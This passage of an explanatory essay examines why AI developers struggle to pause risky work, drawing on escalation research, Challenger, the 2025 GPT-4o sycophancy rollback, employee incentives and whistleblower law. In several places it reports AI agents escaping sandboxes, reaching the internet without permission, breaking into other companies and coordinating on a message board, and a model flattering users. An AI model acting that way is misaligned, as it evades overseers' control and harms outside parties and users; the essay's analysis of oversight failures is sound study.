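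According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders' special share will disappear once most of them have left, and the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms. Shareholders would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors they elect. Mowshowitz believes that until most of the founders leave, they could overrule the trust with the employees' help. He also thinks the trust is better suited to good corporate governance than to judging AI safety.

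Founder control also exists at companies that do not emphasise safety. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so activist shareholders who wanted more caution than management did could not outvote him. They spent years trying to raise children's safety at annual meetings. Meta resisted them, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the same issue, The Straits Times reports.

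## How does a company decide to stop, and why is it often late?

Shareholders can rarely make a developer stop a risky practice, so the decision usually falls to people inside the company. Someone has to notice a warning, work out what it means and pass it to a person with the authority to stop the practice. That person has to decide, and staff then have to carry out the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic had trouble at each of these steps in 2025 and 2026.

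| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Nobody is watching, or the monitoring misses the event | Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins only when it reviewed old test records |
| Interpreting | Staff take a dangerous event for a harmless one | In July 2026 OpenAI's staff treated an overloaded service as a technical fault |
| Passing upward | The people in charge hear only part of the story | Those handling that fault did not know about the agents' message board |
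| Deciding | The case for continuing looks stronger than the case for stopping | OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update in 2025 despite some testers' unease |
| Carrying out | The stop is slow or doesn't work | In September 2026 an automatic stop failed, and the run continued for over two hours |

Even at a fairly good company, a justified warning can fail to lead to a stop. If each of the five steps worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, such a warning would lead to a stop only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

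Interpreting alarms is especially hard because most of them are false. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves a real breach, and a monitor catches every breach but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. In 1,000 runs it would flag one breach and about ten harmless runs. An employee who assumed that every alarm was false would be right about ten times out of eleven, and would get used to being right. Investigators who know how a case ended see only the real alarm, so they tend to judge the staff too harshly.

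### Staw's experiment

People may also resist a warning because they chose the project it threatens. Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) with 240 business students. Each played a financial executive at a struggling company that had $10 million to invest in either its consumer products division or its industrial products division. Half of the students chose the division themselves, and the other half were told that someone else had chosen it. They all then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had done well and the other badly, or the reverse. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

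Students who had picked a failing division themselves gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division about $8 million to $9 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification. Cutting the money would have meant admitting a mistake, and adding more let the students keep hoping that their first choice had been right.

Researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's story to 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the successful division, regardless of who had made the first choice. The researchers left out one step of Staw's procedure, in which the students who made the first choice wrote down their reasons for it. That might matter, since people who have defended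 a choice in writing have more to take back. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis that combined many earlier studies to compare explanations for escalation from more than 35 years of research. In the combined data, people were more likely to persist if they had made the original decision and if they had already spent more. This is better evidence than any one experiment, but it predates these replications, and journals have tended to publish studies that find an effect, which can make a combined result look too strong.

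Persisting can also be the right decision, as *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational* (Zulkey, 2023) argues. Suppose a developer has spent $900 million on a training run, needs another $100 million to finish it, and expects the model to earn $300 million. The project as a whole loses $700 million, but the $900 million is gone either way, so finishing gains $200 million.

Now suppose a warning suggests a 10% chance that finishing the run will lead to an accident costing $5 billion. The expected loss of $500 million is larger than the $200 million gain, so the developer should stop. But the 10% is somebody's estimate, and at 3% the expected loss would be $150 million and the developer should continue. An executive who had argued for spending the $900 million would have a motive to prefer the lower estimate, and could sincerely believe it.

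### How Shoreham and Denver let go

A company can escalate its commitment to a failing project for decades, far longer than a laboratory experiment, which lasts about an hour. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) examines the Shoreham nuclear power plant, which the Long Island Lighting Company announced in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and the plant never went into commercial operation.

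Ross and Staw argue that the reasons for persisting change over time. At first, Shoreham looked like a good investment. As costs rose, managers had their reputations to defend, and eventually the company had put so much money into the plant that abandoning it threatened the company's survival. By then, even a new chief executive with no attachment to the original decision would have faced the same problem.

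Local government opposition didn't end the project quickly either. In 1983 Suffolk County, where the plant stood, concluded that it could not safely evacuate residents after an accident, and New York's governor took the county's side. The company carried on for six more years, then gave up Shoreham under an agreement with the state, which took over the plant for one dollar and let the company raise its electricity prices. The agreement made stopping affordable for the company, largely at its customers' expense.

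In 1992, Denver ordered an automated baggage system for its new airport, in which computers would run small carts on tracks throughout the airport. The system worked so badly that the city repeatedly postponed the airport's opening. According to Zulkey, the airport cost three times its original budget and opened a year and a half late.

*De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) divides withdrawal from a failing project into four phases: recognising the problem, re-examining the existing plan, searching for an alternative, and carrying out an exit. In Denver, the problem became hard to ignore in spring 1994, when carts jammed and bags burst open at a press demonstration of the airport's automated baggage system. The mayor brought in German consultants to examine the system, and they recommended a conventional one with tugs and carts as a backup. The city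 built it, and the airport opened in February 1995 using the automated system for only part of its baggage.

In both projects, outsiders reopened the question of whether to continue, and the people in charge got a way out they could accept. Neither project ended simply because someone inside calculated the costs correctly. An AI developer can stop more easily if it can return customers to an earlier model than if it must pause a training run that has no substitute.

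One remedy is to give the later decision to somebody who did not make the first one. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested advice of this kind in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. The evidence that new decision-makers help is therefore limited, and appointing them would not have solved Shoreham's financial problem. Another proposal is to judge managers by how carefully they decide instead of by how things turn out. A 1992 experiment supported this, but a close replication did not find the same effects, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, part of a public record of replications.

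### Challenger and the burden of proof

The shuttle programme had a different weakness, because its flights kept succeeding. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book examined the launch decision that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. She described a "normalisation of deviance", in which a group gradually accepts as normal events that its own standards once treated as warnings.

The warnings concerned the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. From the second flight, in 1981, engineers sometimes found that hot gas had damaged the rings, although the design allowed for no damage. The shuttle had returned safely, so NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, decided that some damage was acceptable, and they accepted greater damage when it appeared on later flights. In July 1985 NASA formally barred launches because of the problem, but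 then waived the bar for every flight that followed.

On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather the next morning might make the O-rings too stiff to seal. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on the coldest flight so far. NASA managers attacked this reasoning, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. When Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, one told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and the company withdrew its objection.

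Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, whereas normally they had to prove that a launch was safe. This change decided the matter, because the engineers could prove neither. They knew that the coldest flight had suffered serious damage, but hot gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C), which seemed to contradict a link between cold and damage.

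The engineers had compared only the flights with damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without any:

| Ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 0.3%. This slightly overstates the case, because the commission could see the data when it chose the cutoff between cold and warm. Still, the data that would have supported the engineers existed that evening, but they had only hours to find it.

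Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch had never heard that Thiokol first advised against it.

Vaughan argued that NASA's managers largely followed its procedures, and that each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it. A common explanation is that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan's account is more worrying for AI developers, because replacing reckless managers would not help. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet without permission and let the work go on. A few weeks is a short time for deviance to become normal, and staff may have misread what they saw, but each harmless escape still makes the next one look less serious.

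### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already faced a decision with a similar burden of proof, though much less was at stake at the time. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

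OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward a model in training. The company thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small share of users who get the new version with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said it "felt" slightly off. They did not call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

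OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users in the A/B tests had liked the model. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, thought the biggest mistake was giving those results more weight than the testers' impressions. People often enjoy flattery, so the fault could look like an improvement in a test of what users like. The same kind of feedback had also helped cause the fault, so the tests were a less independent check than they seemed.

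Much like Thiokol's engineers, the testers had a suspicion they could not quantify, but they had identified the danger less clearly. So to hold the update, OpenAI would have had to trust a vague feeling over several favourable measurements, and companies that always did this would release very little.

The later steps went much better. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people may have used the flawed version in those days.

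OpenAI could move this fast because it had a working earlier version, had invested little in the new one, and did not have to take away anything users had come to rely on. A rollback under these conditions is weak evidence of how the company would treat a warning about a model that had taken a year to build.

Afterwards, OpenAI made personality, deception and similar problems possible grounds for blocking a launch, and promised to block launches based on testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes. Outsiders can check the announcements, but the promise about testers is harder to check because an update that OpenAI blocks may never become public.

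### Who can stop a run in 30 minutes

OpenAI's 30-minute rule of August 2026 requires staff to show that a serious alert is false, so uncertainty leads to a pause. This reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced.

Fortune described this as a requirement to pause immediately, but OpenAI says only that staff are "expected" to pause, so they may still find a reason not to. The rule is also slower than its name suggests. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, so an hour may pass before anything stops, even if everyone follows the rule. In the September escape, people saw the alert within minutes but the automatic stop failed, so the weakness was now in carrying out the decision.

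False alarms will also make the rule harder to maintain. With the invented numbers above, OpenAI would have to investigate about ten harmless alerts for every real breach, and pause for some of them because nobody could clear them in time. If each pause delayed a large training run by several hours, researchers would soon want the system to classify fewer alerts as critical. OpenAI could then leave the rule's wording unchanged while applying it to fewer alerts. Making pauses less disruptive, for example by saving a run's progress often, would reduce that temptation.

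The rule gives authority to people who are on call, which is unusual among the large developers' published arrangements. Anthropic leaves the decision to top executives, Google DeepMind to internal governance bodies, and Meta to senior managers. These arrangements suit a launch, for which staff can prepare a report over weeks, but they are too slow when an agent is already breaking into another company. Anthropic's classifier for cyber tests can end a task before a person has looked at it, and OpenAI's monitoring for Astra can automatically stop possibly unauthorised activity. People still have to decide whether the whole practice should continue.

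None of this helps an employee who, like GPT-4o's testers, has a bad feeling but no alert. Many oil and construction companies have a broader rule called stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. This does little good if workers are afraid to use it or don't recognise the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had this authority in 2010 but continued after a pressure test gave alarming results. The well blew out that evening and killed 11 of them.

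### Why careful pausing is hard

Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2023 that developers were underestimating this side of the problem. His post *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* examines a popular plan for building advanced AI safely. A developer builds a weak AI and uses it to work out how to align a stronger one, then keeps the stronger one under control while using it to prepare for the next, and so on. The plan works only if the company can go slowly and stop when its methods are not good enough for the next step.

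Stopping at that point would be painful because the company would have a very useful model and be strongly tempted to use it. Arnold thinks a chief executive's good intentions are not enough. In his view, everyone with power in the company would have to see being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. That includes engineers without senior posts, who could become frustrated with a long pause and take what they know to a competitor. A company therefore has to build agreement about stopping before it needs to stop, and hire people who will accept a pause.

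Arnold also distinguishes between being trustworthy and being reliable. He once asked an acquaintance whether Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was adequate for such work. The acquaintance said yes, but Arnold disagreed because he did not consider it a high-reliability organisation. The term describes organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as the operators of aircraft carriers and nuclear plants. They depend on drills, checks and habits that well-meaning people don't have automatically, and a young company that has grown by moving fast will have had little time to acquire them.

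The suspensions of 2026 are some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Arnold's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic paused valuable work, and neither collapsed. But most of those pauses lasted days or weeks, and staff could see what they had to fix. The plan Arnold describes might require a company to wait indefinitely for a scientific advance.

A company might not even decide to begin such a pause. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that catching an AI trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. He expected people at the company to disagree about what the evidence meant, and to have a reason to prefer the harmless explanation because stopping would hurt the company. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack doesn't refute him, because the attack was a break-in at another company, which left little to dispute.

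The September escape is a better test, because the agent asked a chatbot trivial questions, which staff could easily have explained away, and OpenAI still paused. The escape had contradicted a written assumption in OpenAI's safety case, which left less room for the kind of dispute Shlegeris expected.

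## Do companies and the people inside them want the same stop?

People who agree on how dangerous a practice is can disagree about whether to stop it, because both an accident and a pause would hurt some of them more than others.

A simple model makes these differences easier to see. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of a severe accident by *d*. Someone who would lose *L* in the accident and *C* from the pause should want the pause when *d* × *L* > *C*. Their threshold is therefore *C*/*L*, the reduction in risk above which the pause is worthwhile for them. Someone with a lower threshold will want more pauses.

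In a hypothetical case, a severe accident would cost society $1,000 billion and a pause would cost it $3 billion in delayed benefits. The pause is worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 3/1,000, or 0.3 percentage points. The company would lose $300 billion in the accident, its entire value, and $6 billion from the pause, so its threshold is 6/300, or 2 points. A pause that lowered the risk by one point would save society an expected $10 billion at a cost of $3 billion, but would save the company an expected $3 billion at a cost of $6 billion. Society would want this pause and the company would not, and the same is true of any pause that lowers the risk by between 0.3 and 2 points.

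The pause costs the company more than it costs society because some customers would buy from a rival, but most of the gap comes from limited liability. If the company had to pay for all the damage, its threshold would fall to 0.6%. But shareholders can lose only what they have invested, and a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the victims would bear the other $700 billion. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem. It may be worse in practice, since victims must first prove that the company caused their losses.

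An employee might hold $2 million in unvested shares, which she will receive only if she stays for a set time. The accident would make them worthless, and the pause would lower their value by 2%, or $40,000. If she thinks only about her shares, her threshold is 2%, the same as the company's. If she expects to sell soon, and only half of the possible accidents would happen before then, her threshold doubles to 4%.

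Besides losing money, she may fear for her family, worry about her reputation, or dread having helped cause a disaster. If she would pay $10 million to avoid these other harms, her total loss rises to $12 million and her threshold falls to about 0.33%, close to society's.

| Who | Loss in the accident | Cost of the pause | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1,000 billion | $3 billion | 0.3% |
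| Company | $300 billion | $6 billion | 2% |
| Company, if it had to pay for all the damage | $1,000 billion | $6 billion | 0.6% |
| Employee thinking only of her shares | $2 million | $40,000 | 2% |
| The same employee, if she expects to sell soon | $1 million | $40,000 | 4% |
| The same employee, with fear and conscience | $12 million | $40,000 | 0.33% |

An employee may want a pause but do nothing to bring it about. With fear and conscience included, she would gain $80,000 from a pause that lowered the risk by one point. If she had to resign to cause it and lost her $2 million in shares, she would be worse off even if resigning were certain to work. But if she also counts society's gain of $7 billion, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the pause is worth $7 million. Under this model, then, many employees will want a pause that their company doesn't, but few will give up much to get one,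 and those few will be thinking mainly of other people.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that day, and the copy, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By September the total had passed 1,300.

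The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this wording was a good choice because people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but said it was "softpedaling" the danger.

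The letter shows that many employees were worried, but not that they had lower thresholds for stopping than their companies or wanted a stop that their employer was refusing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that senior executives signed it too, including Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. A company can easily support tools that would slow everyone down, since it would not have to pause alone.

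Most employees did not sign. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, used LinkedIn to estimate each company's headcount and calculated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind share is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories worked in other parts of the company. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, not heard about it in time, or preferred to stay out of a public argument. Almost a quarter of those who signed at launch did so anonymously.

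The letter probably did not cause OpenAI's July pause, which had already begun when the letter appeared. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter may have made it easier to extend the pause in August, since OpenAI's managers knew by then that hundreds of their staff were worried about going too fast.

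### Resigning before the shares vest

One of the signatories, Jacob Coxon, went much further and resigned on 7 September in a long post on X. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were locked in a race to get there first.

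Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That answers a common suspicion that AI researchers exaggerate the danger to make their companies look powerful. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he had also criticised OpenAI, and slower AI development would probably hurt both companies.

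How much Coxon gave up is not public. Judging by the model, self-interest alone would rarely justify such a choice, so his resignation is good evidence that he sincerely wanted the companies to change course. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic was doing anything wrong at the time. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race might later lead it to cut corners or skip oversight steps.

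Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of his warning but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees usually have the most shares, so if money determined what people believed, Marks should have found them less concerned than junior employees.

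Someone who believes this may still have a reason to stay. Limited liability would protect nobody in an accident that killed everyone, so even a selfish shareholder should have a low threshold. But *d* is how much a pause would lower the risk, which can be tiny even when the risk is large. Marks says companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. An employee who thinks those competitors would keep building anyway may conclude that a pause by Anthropic alone would hardly help, and that research inside the company would help more.

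The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in 1970 that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. He warned that those who care most about quality may leave first, and then nobody remains to complain effectively. AI companies face the same danger. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned earlier in 2026, citing conflicts of values, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. If the employees who would stop at the lowest level of risk leave, those who remain will on average be more willing to continue.

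Leaving can also strengthen a competitor. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning future AI systems, resigned in 2024 because he thought the company was putting products ahead of safety, then joined Anthropic. These departures gave cautious researchers more influence at one company, but they also helped create the race that Coxon later complained about.

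Coxon's resignation may have had more effect through the public attention it drew than through the loss of his work. His post had more than 115 million views within days. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, believes it brought safety concerns into the mainstream, and that this is why Amodei's 12 September essay calling for a slowdown was so well received. Amodei did not give the resignation as a reason for writing the essay, and Anthropic had already paused some of its testing and training in the summer.

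### Project Maven

Employees have a better chance of stopping something specific that their company can do without. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of it in early 2018. More than 4,000 eventually signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned in protest. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

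Fewer than 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet, had signed. "Pacing the Frontier" attracted a larger share of employees at Anthropic, but the Google employees wanted something that their company could do alone and at little cost. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although Google staff anticipated in internal emails that it might grow to $250 million a year. Alphabet's annual revenue was already above $100 billion, and losing skilled engineers could easily have cost it more than losing the contract.

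Employees can therefore get a practice stopped without persuading the company that it is dangerous. If continuing would cost the company *B* in departures and failed recruitment, it should stop when *d* × *L* + *B* > *C*. In the Maven case, *d* × *L* was probably small from Google's point of view, but *B* was large enough to justify stopping.

The result was still limited. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended, and the Pentagon then continued the programme with other contractors. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the promise not to build weapons. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development amid global competition, and that companies and governments that share values should work together on national security.

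By then, refusing military work probably meant giving up more money, because governments were spending more on AI. Google had also become less tolerant of protest, firing about 50 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google did not cite weaker staff pressure as a reason for changing the policy, but the policy lasted only as long as management chose to keep it. Employees who want a stop to last longer need something that managers can't change alone, such as a law.

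In 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to loosen its restrictions, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take its place. A joint campaign makes sense here because if only one company refused, the other could take the contract.

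Employees also influence policy by choosing where to work. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but it is plausible as long as a few researchers can choose between several rich employers. As AI takes over more of the research, companies will depend less on any one researcher, and this pressure will probably weaken.

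### OpenAI's staff against its board

In November 2023, OpenAI employees reversed a board decision by threatening to leave. On Friday 17 November, the directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had said it had jobs for all of them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

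The directors had not suspended any deployment practice. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had misled the board several times, including about the company's safety processes. The case still matters for suspensions because OpenAI's board formally controlled the company and had a duty to its mission instead of to investors, yet its decision failed when the staff refused to accept it.

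Money is one possible explanation for their refusal. OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, nearly three times its valuation earlier that year, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. In the model, people about to sell are the least willing to accept a costly disruption. But if the employees had all moved to Microsoft, their OpenAI shares would have lost much of their value. Their threat to leave made financial sense only if they expected the board to give in or Microsoft to compensate them.

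Loyalty to Altman explains some of the behaviour better. Pachocki and two other senior researchers resigned on the first evening, before the letter and before Microsoft's offer to the whole staff. They could not have known they would get their jobs back. However, they had worked closely with Altman and Brockman for years, so they may not be representative of the other employees.

Many employees also had reason to distrust the board. The directors never explained in detail what Altman had done, and the employees' letter said the directors lacked the competence to oversee the company. It also claimed the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter and said he regretted his part. Personal loyalty to Altman is unlikely to explain why he signed. But employees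 accepted a settlement that kept Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to remove Altman, on the board. Most of them seem to have cared more about getting Altman back and saving the company than about replacing every director.

The signatures can't show how much each motive mattered, because all three were reasons to sign. Some people may also have signed because their colleagues did. Staff's response to a pause would be more revealing if the pause cost them money and was ordered by leaders they trusted, for reasons they could examine. OpenAI's suspensions in 2026 were closer to this. The company explained them and its staff did not revolt, but the suspensions lasted only weeks.

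Employees now have more at stake. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes many people at OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires looking for charitable uses for their money. Planning to give money away doesn't necessarily make a person more willing to accept a pause. An employee who expects to fund malaria treatment with her shares could sincerely believe that a lower share price would lead to more deaths. A board that wanted a long pause would therefore need to address its staff's moral objections as well as their selfish motives.

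### Chief executives who call for a slowdown

Chief executives have the authority to pause, so calling for a slowdown while their companies carry on looks inconsistent. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters on 8 September, four days before Altman endorsed Amodei's call, that the model it had begun training on 28 August was significantly more powerful than Astra. Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed unilaterally to only one of the three steps he proposed, the embedded evaluators.

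A chief executive can want all companies to pause but refuse to pause alone, because rivals would take the sales and much of the danger would remain. Antitrust law also limits what competitors can agree to among themselves, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. This is a reasonable explanation for not pausing, but also a convenient one, because any company can blame its rivals. It is more credible when the company supports rules that would bind it as well.

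There is some evidence that Amodei is sincere. He asked for mandatory testing on 10 June (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026), before the public knew about that summer's break-ins. Saanya Ojha argues in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that he made the same case when OpenAI was clearly ahead, and kept making it as Anthropic caught up and took the lead. An executive acting only on strategy would have had less reason to want strict rules at every stage. But Anthropic has always presented itself as the careful company, so the same message could have helped its business throughout.

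A slowdown that applied to everyone could also protect the leading companies from competitors. Alberto points out that the timing suited Amodei, since two American companies dominated the frontier and China was too far behind to take advantage. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back the country's AI development. Others saw it as an advertisement for Anthropic's stock market listing. The September essay came two months before the listing, but the November essay, which made more demanding commitments, came 11 days after it, too late to raise the price at which Anthropic sold its shares. This weakens the suspicion but doesn't remove it, because Amodei and his staff still own many shares. Alberto considers Amodei mostly honest and thinks the plan has serious flaws even if Amodei means every word of it.

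It is hard to tell whether a chief executive is cautious out of conviction or strategy, because caution often benefits the company. If a careful policy attracts good researchers, he can adopt it for both reasons. Only decisions where caution and profit conflict are good evidence of his motives. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points". The best example is the months in which it withheld Mythos, though how much it gave up is hard to check.

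Executives' motives are less useful for predicting a stop than what they would do if competition no longer constrained them. An executive who sincerely wants to stop and one who says so for strategic reasons may both carry on while their rivals do. They would behave differently if Congress came close to passing a law that slowed every company, because the sincere one would support it even if his company lost its lead.

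### Non-disparagement terms and whistleblower law

Some companies have made it expensive for employees to disagree in public. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused, although this put nearly $2 million of shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo's shares had already vested, whereas Coxon gave up shares he had not yet received.

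That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report illegal acts, didn't help because many of the risks the group feared were not illegal.

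Employees who warn about AI risks still have limited legal protection. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal law protecting people who report a "substantial and specific" danger covers only government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. California's SB 53 protects warnings about AI safety, but only about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI employee who wanted to report in May 2026 that agents were reaching the internet without permission would have struggled to show that the danger was that large. Yet she would have been reporting an early sign of a serious failure, when a warning is most useful.

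The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies. It would also stop them from using contracts signed in advance to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would not reward people for reporting, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay people who report securities fraud.

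In the model, the bill would reduce what employees risk by reporting a danger without changing anyone's threshold for wanting a pause. It would most help an employee who has evidence but can't afford to lose her job. It would have done little for Coxon, who left voluntarily and was warning about the direction of the whole industry. It also wouldn't require companies to compensate people for shares they lose by resigning.

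Written protections may also fail because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove the real reason for the firing. At Meta, two people who had anonymously helped a Senate inquiry into child safety allege that the company fired them for it, according to EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). Employees elsewhere will notice such cases whether or not the allegations are true, and may decide to keep quiet.

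Even when whistleblowers are well protected, their reports can't stop anything unless the person who receives them has the power to act. No federal law yet lets an American agency halt a training run because it is unsafe, so whistleblower protection would do more if Congress also created that power. The regulator would still need company employees to tell it which runs to examine.

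## Will one developer stop if its rivals carry on?

A developer will sometimes stop while its rivals carry on, as OpenAI did in the summer and autumn of 2026. This is most likely when the accident it fears would mainly hurt the developer itself. If a break-in by its own agents would lead to lawsuits and investigations, a pause removes that danger whatever other companies do. Other accidents would hurt every developer no matter whose model caused them, for example by leading governments to shut down the whole industry. A developer that pauses alone to prevent such an accident removes only its own share of the danger and loses customers to its rivals.

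### A two-company example

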